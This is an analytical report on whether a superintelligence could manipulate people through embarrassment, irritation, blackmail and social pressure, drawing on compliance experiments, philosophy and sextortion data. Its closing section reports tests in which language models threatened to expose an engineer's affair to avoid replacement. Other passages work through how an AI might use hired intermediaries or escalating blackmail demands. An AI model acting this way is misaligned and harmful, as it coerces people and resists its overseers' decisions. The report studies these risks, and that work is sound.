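# Whether a superintelligence would manipulate people through embarrassment, irritation and social pressure

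## The argument and its four claims

In this report, a superintelligence is an artificial mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field, including social skill. Nobody has built one. Writers on the risks of building one have long argued that it could get its way by influencing people, without using force. It might talk its operators into giving it more access, or win supporters who act for it in the physical world. The usual name for this ability is social manipulation.

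A narrower version of the argument concerns the small social weaknesses that nearly everyone has. People agree to things so as not to make a scene. They pay to keep a secret. They give in to make a nuisance stop, and they go along with a group that they privately think is wrong. If these reactions are regular enough, a much more capable mind could perhaps play on them as a good salesman does, only better and on more people at once. This version has no founding text and no single inventor. It is a special case of the wider claim about social manipulation, and it needs four things to be true:

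1. People react to embarrassment, irritation and social pressure in predictable ways.
2. Another party can trigger those reactions through communication alone.
3. Greater intelligence would make the triggering much more effective.
4. A superintelligence with aims of its own would have reason to do it.

Any of these claims can be false even if the others are true. For example, a reaction can be predictable across a crowd but not in any one person. If a trick works on six people in ten, its user can expect it to work on roughly six hundred out of a thousand, but can't count on it to work on the one engineer who holds the password. That average is good enough for mass fraud, but not for getting past a particular guard.

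Claim 2 matters because software has no face and cannot be physically present among people. It has only text, perhaps a voice or a generated image, and whatever it can get other people to do. There is some evidence that text can be enough to influence people in general. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments at Google DeepMind with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Participants gave an opinion on a question of public policy, finance or health, then either discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or, in the control group, turned over cards with one-sided information. The model had a covert goal, and in one condition it also had instructions to use specific manipulative cues. The conversations changed both beliefs and behaviour. This is only weak support for claim 2, because the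 measure counts every change of mind, including any that a sound argument produced. How often the model used manipulative cues also did not consistently predict its success.

Claim 3 depends on there being room to improve on skilled human manipulators. If a practised con artist already gets most of what embarrassment can yield, a superintelligence would gain little more from each victim, though it may reach far more of them. How persuasive a superhuman system could be is disputed.

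Claim 4 moves from ability to motive. In the DeepMind experiments, the researchers supplied the covert goal. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) places its section on influence and manipulation under malicious use, where a person has the bad intention, and treats loss of control under malfunctions. Claim 4 combines the two topics, since it has the system manipulating people to achieve its own aim. Even a system with such an aim might do better by arguing honestly or paying people.

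### Three kinds of habit, four levers

The phrase "irritating or embarrassing habits" can mean three different things. It can mean a person's habit of giving in to avoid awkwardness, as when a woman signs a petition because the man with the clipboard is standing in front of her. It can mean a private habit, such as gambling, that a person fears would damage his reputation if it were exposed. Or it can mean a habit of the manipulator's, such as phoning someone every evening until they give in to get some peace.

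A lever is a predictable human reaction that another party can trigger to change what a person does. Each kind of habit gives one, and the pull of a group adds a fourth:

- awkwardness, where the target says yes because saying no would be embarrassing;
- exposure, where the target gives in so that a secret stays secret;
- irritation, where the target gives in to end an annoyance, or acts rashly out of anger;
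- crowd pressure, where the target goes along because everyone else seems to.

Embarrassment, irritation and social pressure can produce compliance, which means doing what someone asks whether or not one's beliefs have changed.

Philosophers know most of these tactics well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) opens with an example in which Irving has failed to reason Tonya into doing what he wants. It lists ten things he might try next, including nagging her continually, convincing her that her friends will scorn her, and making it clear that he will sulk and turn irritable if she refuses. The list leaves out blackmail over a secret because in the example Irving is unwilling to resort to coercion.

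### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Suppose a friend wants you to take the earlier train. If she shows you the timetable and points out that the later one leaves you four minutes to change platforms, she is using rational persuasion, which means changing someone's mind with honest reasons that they can inspect and reject. If she mostly wants company, and mentions that the whole group has booked the early train and seemed a bit surprised that you hadn't, she is using manipulation, which means influencing someone by getting around their judgment, usually without their full awareness. If your boss tells you to take the early train or lose your job, that is coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening bad consequences if they refuse.

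Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind make nearly the same distinctions. They say rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, manipulation deliberately bypasses or degrades the person's ability to reason, and coercion forcibly restricts their choices. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation. They also class manipulation as a kind of persuasion, so experimental results reported as "persuasion" in this broad sense may include both rational persuasion and manipulation.

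Manipulation seems to differ from coercion only in degree. The Stanford entry describes a family of theories that put influence on a scale of pressure, with rational persuasion at zero, coercion at the maximum and manipulation in between. Its example comes from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes it plain that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but he takes the drug anyway because refusing would be "awkward and difficult" and he wants to stay on good terms with the doctor.

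Two other writers in the same tradition, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, say that pressure becomes coercion when it is too strong to reasonably expect a rational person to resist. By that test, threatening to reveal something mildly silly about a person is manipulation, but the threat becomes coercion if the revelation would be ruinous.

Researchers disagree about where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins, and the answer affects whether using embarrassment, irritation or social pressure counts as manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on manipulative tactics in language models, says only that manipulation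 "often" operates covertly. This weaker claim seems right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose, and most people would still call it manipulation. Peer pressure and guilt trips are just as visible. A definition that requires secrecy would exclude much of the influence that works through embarrassment, irritation and social pressure.

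Calling any non-rational influence manipulative, the obvious repair, would include far too much. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body work on the emotions even when they tell a smoker nothing new. A good suit at a job interview also influences people, though it is poor evidence of what its wearer is like on a normal day. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and some evidence suggests that more patients accept it when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate, though both figures are true. People disagree about whether choosing the first is manipulation.

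The philosopher Robert Noggle has proposed that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake is a faulty belief or feeling when someone is tricked, and acting against their better judgment when they are pressured. This describes the woman with the petition rather well, since she signs even though she knows she would prefer not to. According to the encyclopedia, it is unsettled whether the account will convince people.

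Others have given up on a strict definition. Cohen (2025) writes in *An Elusive Concept* that manipulation is pervasive and poorly understood. According to the encyclopedia, he thinks an influence is more manipulative the more it has of several features, including a lack of transparency and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses. He even counts much of what people do every day to spare each other awkwardness as manipulation, and so denies that manipulation is typically bad.

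The four claims can hold despite this vagueness, since a rough test is enough for most cases. The test comes from the philosopher Claudia Mills, who wrote that a manipulator is interested in reasons only as "causal levers". If a worse reason, or no reason, would have worked just as well, the influence was not rational persuasion.

### In what sense a machine can manipulate

The word "deliberately" in the DeepMind definition is hard to apply to software, because it isn't obvious that software intends anything. The Stanford entry describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different content, layouts and notifications on users and keeps whatever increases some target behaviour, such as purchases or votes for a candidate. The algorithm could well settle on features that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them, even though nobody intended that result.

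One response is to drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* explains why doing so too quickly is a mistake. In its example, someone triggers a sudden desire in a man called Daniel to get drunk and relive the early excitement of an old relationship. The influence bypasses Daniel's reasoning, but the other person has not manipulated him. The philosophers who wrote it still hope to repair the intention-free view so that it counts the algorithms as manipulative but excludes cases like Daniel's.

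Requiring a conscious intention also has odd results, even for humans. Kate Manne, whom the encyclopedia discusses, describes a woman who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts look like an attempt to make the relatives feel guilty, though she isn't conscious of trying to do that. Small children also manipulate their parents before they can make complicated plans.

Michael Klenk's definition of manipulation suits machines best. For him, to manipulate people is to influence them without regard for whether the method shows them any reason to do what one wants. A program that chooses its messages purely by results fits this definition, whatever goes on inside it. The superintelligence in claim 4 is an easier case, since it is already assumed to have aims and the ability to plan for them. But Klenk's definition is still useful because it shows how a system could come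 to use embarrassment, irritation and social pressure with no plan to manipulate anybody, as when a process that selects for results finds that pestering works.

### Where the idea comes from

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises them:

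| Superpower | What the AI would use it for |
| --- | --- |
| Intelligence amplification | Raising its own intelligence |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Escaping human control, getting support, encouraging the actions it wants |
| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure; escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
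| Economic productivity | Making money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI could be more persuasive than any living salesman and still not qualify. An AI that started without social skills might also acquire them, since strong abilities in AI research could let it build them itself. In his takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret and pretends to be nice before it acts openly. Embarrassment and nagging don't appear in the summary, and an AI that was pretending to be nice would have to use both sparingly.

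The same post quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who denies that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares the gap between a supercomputer and a man to that between a man and a mouse. Davis asks what follows if the gap is more like that between an elephant and a mouse.

Users of the forum LessWrong discussed the idea of an AI "hacking" humans. *Hacking humans* (Armstrong, 2017) separates three meanings of the phrase: the AI gets a person to do a specific thing, it changes the person's values, or it overwhelms their independence so completely that they become a weak extension of the AI. The four levers fall mainly under the first meaning, which is the mildest.

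A commenter objected that people have done all this to one another for thousands of years. Armstrong answered that people judge methods of influence partly by how strong they are. They accept twenty minutes of quiet rational conversation but consider twenty days of sleeplessness and repetition brainwashing. He worried that an AI could get the effects of brainwashing from what looks like quiet conversation. He also argued, more formally, that if an AI could convince any human of anything under certain conditions, then those conditions don't contain it, and conversation under them is unlikely to lead to the truth. Another commenter doubted the premise, arguing that being a computer doesn't confer charisma and that an AI would have to understand people's social feelings better than people do to outdo human charmers.

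The most vivid version is in Peter Watts's novel *Echopraxia* (2014), in which scientists have resurrected "vampires", an extinct species of near-humans who preyed on ordinary people and could outthink them. One of them, Valerie, clicks her sharpened teeth and taps her fingers on whatever is nearby. According to TV Tropes, a wiki that catalogues plot devices, these apparent tics are part of how she "brainhacks" people so that she can give them seizures on command.

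The novel is only a loose parallel. Valerie is not an AI, and her clicking works on the nervous system rather than on manners, so a victim who didn't mind the noise would presumably still have the seizure. Matt Hilliard, reviewing the book for Strange Horizons, counts the vampires among its posthumans, beings descended from or built by humans, with abilities far beyond human ones. He calls the vampires the one false note in an otherwise rigorous setting, because a brain of human scale, built on human principles, should not be able to predict chaotic events as theirs do. He also notes that Watts does not show readers the posthumans' thinking. Valerie's methods work because Watts wrote a world in which they do, so the novel can illustrate the argument but is not evidence for it.

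## Awkwardness: why people agree to avoid an embarrassing refusal

Outside fiction, the evidence that people agree to requests to avoid awkwardness comes mostly from experiments in which one person asks another for something and researchers count who agrees. Suppose a man with a clipboard asks a woman to sign a petition. If she says no, she implies that his cause is silly or that he had no business stopping her, and she expects this to embarrass them both. Signing takes five seconds and ends the encounter pleasantly, so she signs.

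In *Interaction Ritual* (1967), the sociologist Erving Goffman described the social rules behind this reaction. He uses "face" to mean the positive image of himself that a person claims by how he acts in an encounter. People guard their own face, and others expect them to protect everyone else's too. So people usually let one another's claims stand, at least while they are talking. Goffman calls this a "working" acceptance and says it tends to rest on lip service.

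He mentions in a footnote that street salesmen exploit the rule. The salesman acts so that he will look foolish unless the customer buys, and the reluctant customer buys to spare him and to avoid a scene. Salesmen were using this pressure long before psychologists measured it.

Embarrassment is an effective penalty partly because it spreads. Goffman writes that when one person discredits another, both may feel ashamed, and the one who did it sometimes has more to be ashamed of because he had been posing as a tactful man. Bystanders become uncomfortable too. But Goffman adds that some offences cause moral indignation and no unease. An asker who goes too far may therefore lose this advantage, since an indignant person has less trouble saying no.

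### How often people say yes

Goffman described social behavior but did not quantify it. *If you need help, just ask* (Flynn and Lake, 2008) tested whether people can predict how others will respond to a direct request for help. In three studies, people underestimated the likelihood of agreement by as much as 50%. Two more studies reproduced the error by assigning people the role of asker or potential helper. Askers seem to overlook how unpleasant it is to refuse.

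Lake, who now publishes as Vanessa Bohns, has continued this work with others. Across at least 12 studies, participants have asked more than 14,000 strangers to do things such as fill in a questionnaire or lend a phone. The askers consistently expected more refusals than they got. Some participants asked strangers to do something improper, such as tell a lie or vandalise a library book.

The error could help a manipulator in two ways. People who are sure they would refuse have little reason to prepare for being asked. And a human con artist who makes the same mistake will ask for less than he could get, whereas a system that made many requests and recorded the answers would learn how often people actually agree.

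People may agree out of kindness as well as to avoid awkwardness. Zhao and Epley argue in *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* that people tend to assume others act out of self-interest, and so may underestimate how much others want to help. Someone who lends a stranger a phone may simply be kind. Kindness is harder to see in the library-book request, though a person could still do it as a favour to the asker. Both motives probably operate in most of these encounters, and we can't separate them using the rate of agreement alone.

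Newark and his co-authors suspect that people making requests often wrongly assume that someone who has refused once will refuse again. If refusing is uncomfortable, a person who has just done it may be reluctant to do it a second time.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

Most of these requests were small, but Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested a much more intrusive one to find out whether people who agree to a police search feel free to refuse. They brought 203 undergraduates into a laboratory. An experimenter asked roughly half of them to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that the experimenter could take the phones out of the room "to check for some things". The other half only imagined the request and predicted what would happen.

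Of the 103 students who faced the real request, 100 handed over their phones. Among those who only imagined it, 28% thought they would do so, and 14% thought a reasonable person would. Half of the participants in the study kept passwords or other sensitive information on their phones. Yet 56 students complied without hesitating, and fewer than ten asked what the search was for. When they asked, the experimenter mentioned a list of illegal apps but declined to say which apps were on it.

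In a second experiment, the experimenter told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their participation or payment. Most of them believed it. Even so, 44 of 53 handed over an unlocked phone, compared with 47 of the 52 who weren't told this. The difference is not statistically significant, but with about fifty people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Sommers and Bohns conclude that people comply for social reasons, so giving them information doesn't help much. Refusing is still just as rude when people know they won't be penalized for it.

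The students may also have trusted that nobody would harm them in a paid university study. The researchers asked how awkward it was to refuse, but they combined the answers with ratings of comfort, pressure, ease and freedom into a single score. That score averaged 3.3 out of 7 among the students who faced the request and 4.1 among those who imagined it. The gap is real, but it shows moderate pressure and doesn't isolate embarrassment.

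Police data suggest that the misprediction, at least, extends beyond students. In one six-month period in 2006, the Los Angeles police asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search, and all but three agreed. Online participants, offered a dollar for a nearly exact guess, estimated on average that 65% had agreed. Drivers may well have been afraid of the police, though, so their agreement is weak evidence about the effect of awkwardness. *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* (Sommers and Bohns, 2024), a later article, reports that the error holds up across different types of search, consequences and groups of people.

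### Milgram's experiments and the rival readings

The best-known experiments on compliance are Stanley Milgram's, from the early 1960s. An experimenter told ordinary people to give increasingly severe electric shocks to a protesting victim. The shocks were fake, but the participants didn't know that, and most continued to levels they had reason to think were dangerous. The usual reading is that people obey authority. The experimenter wore a technician's coat, and when participants wanted to stop, he urged them to continue.

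In 2001, the psychologist John Sabini and his colleagues proposed a different reading, which Sommers and Bohns discuss. To stop, a participant had to accuse the experimenter, in effect, of doing something immoral. Sabini's group thinks that people found this mortifying, and that they went on doing something terrible partly to avoid the embarrassment.

In Milgram's experiments, fewer participants continued to the highest shock when the experimenter gave his instructions by phone. Embarrassment could explain this, since refusing is less awkward by phone than face to face. Authority explains it nearly as well, since an experimenter is less imposing on the phone than in the room. Bohns's street experiments are better evidence that embarrassment can work without authority, because the askers had hardly any, but none of them asked a stranger to hurt someone. Both causes probably contributed in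 Milgram's laboratory, and the phone result doesn't show how much each did.

Another difference, noted by the legal scholar Ric Simmons, is that Milgram's experimenter gave commands, telling people that they had no choice, whereas the student experimenters in the phone study made a polite request. The students also wore their ordinary clothes and accepted any refusal at once. Their success therefore depended less on orders, though some participants may still have seen them as authority figures.

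Sommers and Bohns also consider whether people hand over their phones without really thinking. The psychologist Robert Cialdini calls this "click, whirr", where a familiar cue sets off a familiar routine. The request came with a vague reason, which may be enough. The 56 students who didn't hesitate fit this explanation fairly well. In the later research, people who faced the request also reported more mindlessness than forecasters had predicted.

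People were slow to recognize embarrassment as a cause of behavior because it is hard to imagine from a distance. In experiments by Leaf Van Boven and colleagues, students overestimated how willing they would be to perform an embarrassing dance in public. Students who had just watched a frightening film made better predictions, perhaps because they were already anxious. A judge, security trainer or reader sitting calmly at a desk is likely to underestimate the effect of embarrassment too.

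Which of these explanations is right matters a good deal for an artificial asker. If people comply by routine, any message with the right cue might work, whoever sends it. If they defer to authority, a machine could borrow a title or a letterhead. But if they comply to avoid embarrassing someone, the request has to involve someone who can be embarrassed.

### When rejecting advice looks like an accusation

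Advice can create the same difficulty as a request. Suppose a doctor invites a patient to join a drug trial. If the patient declines, the doctor will probably assume that he is cautious or happy with his current treatment. But if she first mentions that she receives a fee for each patient who joins, he may seem to be calling her corrupt if he declines. The disclosure gives him a good reason to doubt her advice but also makes it more awkward to reject.

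Sunita Sah, George Loewenstein and Daylian Cain call the fear of signalling distrust "insinuation anxiety". Their earlier paper, *The Burden of Disclosure*, reported six experiments in which disclosing a conflict of interest could lower people's trust in advice and still increase the pressure to follow it, partly because they felt obliged to satisfy the adviser's interests. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018) then examined the fear of signalling distrust, using three medical scenarios and a field experiment in which both parties had money at stake.

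In the Los Angeles Times, researchers described an experiment in which a man offered passengers a choice that included a lottery. When he gave no advice, 8% chose the lottery, compared with 20% when he recommended it. When he also admitted that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% chose it, although they said they trusted him less. They explained that turning him down would have implied that the bonus had biased him.

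Some passengers may simply have wanted the adviser to get his bonus, as the idea of an obligation would suggest. Their own explanations fit better with insinuation anxiety, but people don't always know why they did something. In either case, the adviser was open about his motives, which is a common safeguard against bad influence, and here that openness more than doubled the rate of compliance.

### When the asker is a machine

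In all of these experiments, the asker or adviser was human. It is unclear how much of the effect would remain without a human in the room, but a comparison of face-to-face and emailed requests gives some indication. In *Ask in Person*, Roghanizad and Bohns (2016) had students predict how many strangers would agree to a request, then make that request either in person or by email. In one experiment, the students asked people to fill in a questionnaire. In another, they asked people who had already agreed to a paid task to also check a document for grammatical mistakes without pay.

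| Request | How the student asked | Average predicted to agree | Average who agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fill in a questionnaire | In person | 5.1 of 10 | 7.2 of 10 |
| Fill in a questionnaire | By email | 5.5 of 10 | 0.2 of 10 |
| Check a document, unpaid | In person | 4.4 of 7 | 5.4 of 7 |
| Check a document, unpaid | By email | 4.1 of 7 | 2.4 of 7 |

With the questionnaire, email almost eliminated the effect. Someone who gets an unwanted email doesn't have to refuse. He can delete it or never open it, and the sender learns nothing about his opinion of her. A person using a chatbot can likewise close the window.

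The second experiment is more encouraging for a would-be manipulator. Among people who had already replied to its email and agreed to do something, about a third took on the extra work. But the evidence is thin, because only 44 of the 210 people who received the email completed the paid task, and the researchers drew repeatedly from those 44 to simulate a full sample.

Reduced awkwardness explains only part of the gap. People asked by email reported slightly less discomfort about refusing than people asked in person (2.98 against 3.35 on the researchers' scale). The difference in trust in the asker was much larger (4.37 against 5.66), and sympathy was also lower by email. Roghanizad and Bohns attribute the students' inflated expectations of email to distrust and the resulting lack of empathy. If they are right, text reduces goodwill towards a stranger more than it reduces the discomfort of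 refusing. An assistant that someone has used every day for a year is not a stranger, so it might still be able to exploit some of that discomfort, provided that people feel any when refusing a machine.

People are polite to machines to some extent. DiPaola and Calo's *Socio-Digital Vulnerability* describes an experiment by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass in which people rated their experience with a computer. They gave kinder ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they used an identical one or pen and paper, as if frankness might hurt the computer's feelings. But a kind rating does the rater no harm, so the experiment is weak evidence that people would give up a password to spare a machine's feelings.

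Goffman's theory allows for such politeness toward software but suggests that it should usually be weak. He writes that embarrassment concerns the impression a person makes on others he feels to be present, whether real or imagined. He also applies the idea of face to contact through a medium, so software is not excluded merely because it communicates in text. But he quotes a senior civil servant's cynical remark that the importance of feelings depends on the importance of the person who has them, so that a junior clerk's need no regard and a permanent secretary's matter a great deal. Most people presumably consider a customer-service bot considerably less important than a junior clerk, so they would see little need to spare its feelings.

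They would then find it easier to refuse the bot than a person, so awkwardness would put much less pressure on them to agree. The same ease may lead people to tell a machine things they would hide from a human, which matters more for exposure than for awkwardness.

Some users care what a machine thinks of them, or at least act as if they do. DiPaola and Calo describe what happened in 2023 after Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika, a companion chatbot. Its maker stopped it from engaging in erotic conversation, and it began to turn down users' advances. Some had formed romantic attachments to it, and users were so distressed that the company posted information on suicide prevention. A user in that state would plausibly find it painful to refuse the chatbot a favour. But these users were reacting to rejection by the chatbot, and the episode doesn't show that they would have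 done what it asked.

Designers can also make a machine appear to have feelings that a refusal would hurt. DiPaola and Calo take an example from the legal scholar Woodrow Hartzog, in which a robot vacuum cleaner acts sad to sell its owner a software upgrade. Like Goffman's salesman, it shows disappointment that the customer can end by paying. This works only if the owner feels sorry for the vacuum cleaner. Some owners would, but others would find the act ridiculous or annoying.

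Insinuation anxiety should be especially easy to weaken when the advice comes from a machine. If a travel website's chatbot recommends a hotel and discloses that the website earns a commission, the customer can ignore the advice without accusing anyone to their face. The pressure would return if a person saw the refusal. For example, an employee who overrules a program's recommendation may worry about offending the manager who chose the program.

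If a system passes for human, it doesn't matter whether machines have face, because its target believes there is a person to offend. He should feel about as awkward as he would with a real person on the same channel. But that awkwardness may have little effect. The emailed questionnaires came from real students at the recipients' own university, and almost nobody complied. A disguised system would also need to earn trust, perhaps by spending weeks as a helpful colleague before it asked for anything improper. It would also risk being discovered, and the target would then probably stop caring about its feelings.

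A request made by voice should be somewhat harder to refuse than one made by email. Someone on the phone can't leave a request unanswered for two days, because silence is awkward and hanging up is rude. A voice can also sound hurt or hopeful. But in Milgram's phone variation, obedience dropped even though the voice belonged to a real experimenter whom people took seriously. The pressure of a voice request probably falls somewhere between that of an email and that of a visit, but these experiments don't establish where.

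Perhaps the most effective way for a machine to use awkwardness is to have a human make the request. A system that controlled a company's messages could send a contractor to the front desk with a plausible work order, and he would ask the receptionist to open the server room. The contractor needn't know that anything is wrong. To refuse, the receptionist would have to turn away a man standing in front of her who has come across town to do his job. The system would first have to persuade or pay him to go, but an ordinary booking may be enough.

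## Exposure: embarrassing secrets as a threat

People may tell a machine things that they would hide from a person, and anyone who holds such a secret can threaten to reveal it. A blackmailer has to learn an embarrassing fact, convince the victim that he will reveal it if she refuses a demand, and then collect. Software may be good at learning the fact, but collecting is harder because the victim has to believe that the blackmailer will keep the secret if she gives in.

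### Getting hold of the secret

In 2014, researchers at the University of Southern California tested whether people worry less about being judged when they think only a computer is listening. For *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues recruited 239 adults through Craigslist for a health interview with an animated woman on a screen. She nodded, smiled and said she was sorry to hear bad news. The researchers told some participants that she was fully automated, and others that a person in another room was watching and controlling her. Separately, they varied whether a person really was controlling her, so they could distinguish the effect of the belief from the effect of the machine.

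People who thought they were talking to a computer reported less fear of being judged (16.5 against 18.6 on the questionnaire's scale) and made less effort to look good (56.3 against 59.8). Who was really in control made no detectable difference to either score.

These gaps are modest, and the second barely reached statistical significance. The researchers also had to drop many sessions, including those of participants who misremembered or disbelieved what they had been told about the interviewer, which left 154 people. The scores come from questionnaires about how people felt about opening up, so they don't measure how much people revealed. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014), a university news article, describes what appears to be the same experiment. It reports that people who believed no human was watching were more open even when the interviewer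 asked what they felt guilty about, and that they showed more intense signs of sadness on video.

Gratch and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis, by Weisband and Kiesler (1996), which also found that people disclose more to computerised questionnaires than through traditional methods. The difference was especially large for illegal, unethical or stigmatised information, which is the kind a blackmailer would want.

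The effect may change as people get used to a system. In a study by Vardoulakis that Gratch and colleagues mention, over time people tried harder to make a good impression on an animated character but less hard to make one on a text-based system. If that result holds for chatbots, which mostly use text, their regular users would become franker.

One participant who knew that people were listening complained afterwards, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." The participant was worried about a human audience. A chatbot doesn't seem like one, though it may be able to email other people what it has been told.

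Software can also learn secrets that nobody tells it. An assistant that sorts a company's email will come across some, and it might guess others. Robin Staab and colleagues reported in 2023 that language models could often infer where a Reddit user lived, or roughly what he earned, from posts in which he hadn't stated either. A guess is less useful for blackmail than a confession or an email, because the victim can deny it, and a wrong guess reveals that the blackmailer is bluffing.

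### What silence is worth to the victim

Suppose a man is having an affair, and someone threatens to tell his wife unless he does a favour. If he refuses, there is some chance *r* that she finds out. If he yields, there is still some chance *y*, because the blackmailer may tell her anyway. Call the harm of exposure *H* and the cost of the favour *D*. Refusing costs him *rH* on average. Yielding costs him *D* + *yH*. So yielding pays only if

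*D* < (*r* − *y*) × *H*

In other words, all he can buy is a reduction in the risk. With a harm of 100, some possible values are:

| Chance of exposure if he refuses | Chance of exposure if he yields | Most that yielding is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 55 |

The secret is equally damaging and the threat equally credible in every row. Only the victim's trust in the promise of silence changes, and as it grows, the value of yielding rises from 0 to 55. A blackmailer therefore needs the victim to believe the promise as well as the threat.

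A victim can't be sure that paying will end the threat. Someone who hands over the only print of a photograph has nothing left to threaten with, but nobody can prove that he has deleted every copy of a file. Paying once also shows the blackmailer that the victim will pay. Suppose yielding is worth 55 to the victim, as in the last row, and the blackmailer demands 20. The victim pays because 20 is less than 55. A month later the blackmailer demands another 20, and the victim pays again for the same reason, since he can't recover the first payment. After three payments he has spent 60, which is more than silence was worth to him at the start, and the blackmailer still has the secret. The victim should have counted the later demands when deciding whether to make the first payment.

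The threat itself has a similar weakness. Once the blackmailer has told the wife, he can no longer sell his silence, so carrying out the threat gains him little unless other victims hear about it. A victim who sees this may put the chance of exposure after refusal well below 0.6. A system that blackmailed thousands of people would have more reason than a lone criminal to punish refusals and keep its promises, because its reputation would be worth more. But its victims can't easily vouch for it to one another when each is hiding something, and a reputation for blackmail would attract the police.

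The victim's third option is to confess. If he tells his wife himself, the blackmailer can no longer affect whether she finds out, so *r* − *y* falls to zero. Confessing is painful, but it may do less damage than having her hear it from a stranger. If it would cost him 40, confessing is better than refusing, which costs 60 on average, and better than yielding to any demand above 35 on the terms in the last row.

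Whether a threat works also depends on what the blackmailer demands. A superintelligence might want an engineer to copy a password or leave a server connected to the internet, and doing so could end his career. If he rates that harm at 80, a threat worth 55 won't move him. The superintelligence would do better to start with a small demand, such as forwarding a dull internal document against company rules. The engineer would then have two secrets, and the second could get him fired. If the harm of exposure has risen from 100 to 200, the same chances make yielding worth 110, which is more than the 80 he risks by copying the password.

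These calculations apply only if the victim is calm enough to make them. A frightened person may exaggerate the harm, or pay without considering what the promise of silence is worth.

### Sextortion

Sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish sexual images of the victim, shows how such threats work between humans. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). It passed on more than 5,700 of them, all involving minors, to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

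Some offenders begin with the threat and claim to have an image already. More often, according to the FBI, the victim thinks they have met someone their own age who wants a relationship, or someone offering something of value. Once the offender has an image, he threatens to publish it unless the victim sends more. Complying gives him more to threaten with, as it did in the engineer's case. An offender who falsely claims to have an image doesn't need to obtain one first, since the threat can work on anyone who believes him.

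Shame also helps the offender because it can keep victims from getting advice. The FBI says that shame, fear and confusion often prevent victims from asking for help or reporting the abuse. A victim who tells nobody has only the offender's word for what will happen next, whereas a friend or a police officer might point out that giving in rarely ends the matter.

The FBI also gives the number of reports and the money lost for each age group. Dividing one by the other gives an average loss:

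| Age | Reports | Total loss | Average loss per report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $115 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $835 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,204 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,433 |

Older victims lost more per report, perhaps because they had more to lose. But the losses in the table total only about $44 million. Investment fraud drew a similar number of complaints that year (72,984) and cost its victims $8.6 billion, nearly 200 times as much. On these figures, con artists get far more money by promising people a profit than by threatening to expose them.

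The comparison probably understates what threats of exposure can extract. Many offenders demand images, which aren't counted as losses. A person who refuses and reports the threat counts as a report with no loss. People who paid the most to protect a secret also have the strongest reason to keep it from the FBI. For the same reasons, nobody can work out from these numbers what share of victims gave in.

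### Models that threatened to reveal an affair

Language models have made threats of this kind in tests. Anthropic described one such test in its 2025 safety document for its Claude 4 models, and the programmer Simon Willison quotes the passage in a blog post (Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*). Claude Opus 4 had access to emails implying that it would soon be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

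In June 2025, Anthropic published a larger study, also called *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models and found the problem in other developers' models too. The models were given harmless business goals in simulated settings. According to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*, they misbehaved when they faced either a threat to their existence or a conflict with the company's direction. Nolan's (2025) Fortune article, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported a highest blackmail rate of 96%, from which we can infer little about the typical model. Developers have since released several generations of models, and a rate from mid-2025 is no guide to how often those would blackmail someone.

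One objection is that the scenario is contrived. The inbox reveals both that the model will soon be replaced and that the man responsible is having an affair, so the connection is obvious. Anthropic's researchers also deliberately left the model few other ways to reach its goal. A model trained on many stories might treat this as another one and continue the plot.

Even if that explains the threat, it is not very reassuring, since a model that continues the story in a real inbox sends a real threat. Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the situation seemed real than when it wrote that it was probably in a test. One would expect the opposite if it were only playing along, though what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The objection is stronger when applied to frequency, because few real inboxes contain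 this coincidence. The 96% rate in the test is therefore almost useless for estimating how often a deployed model would blackmail anybody. Anthropic's researchers advised caution about giving models sensitive information and a job with little human oversight.

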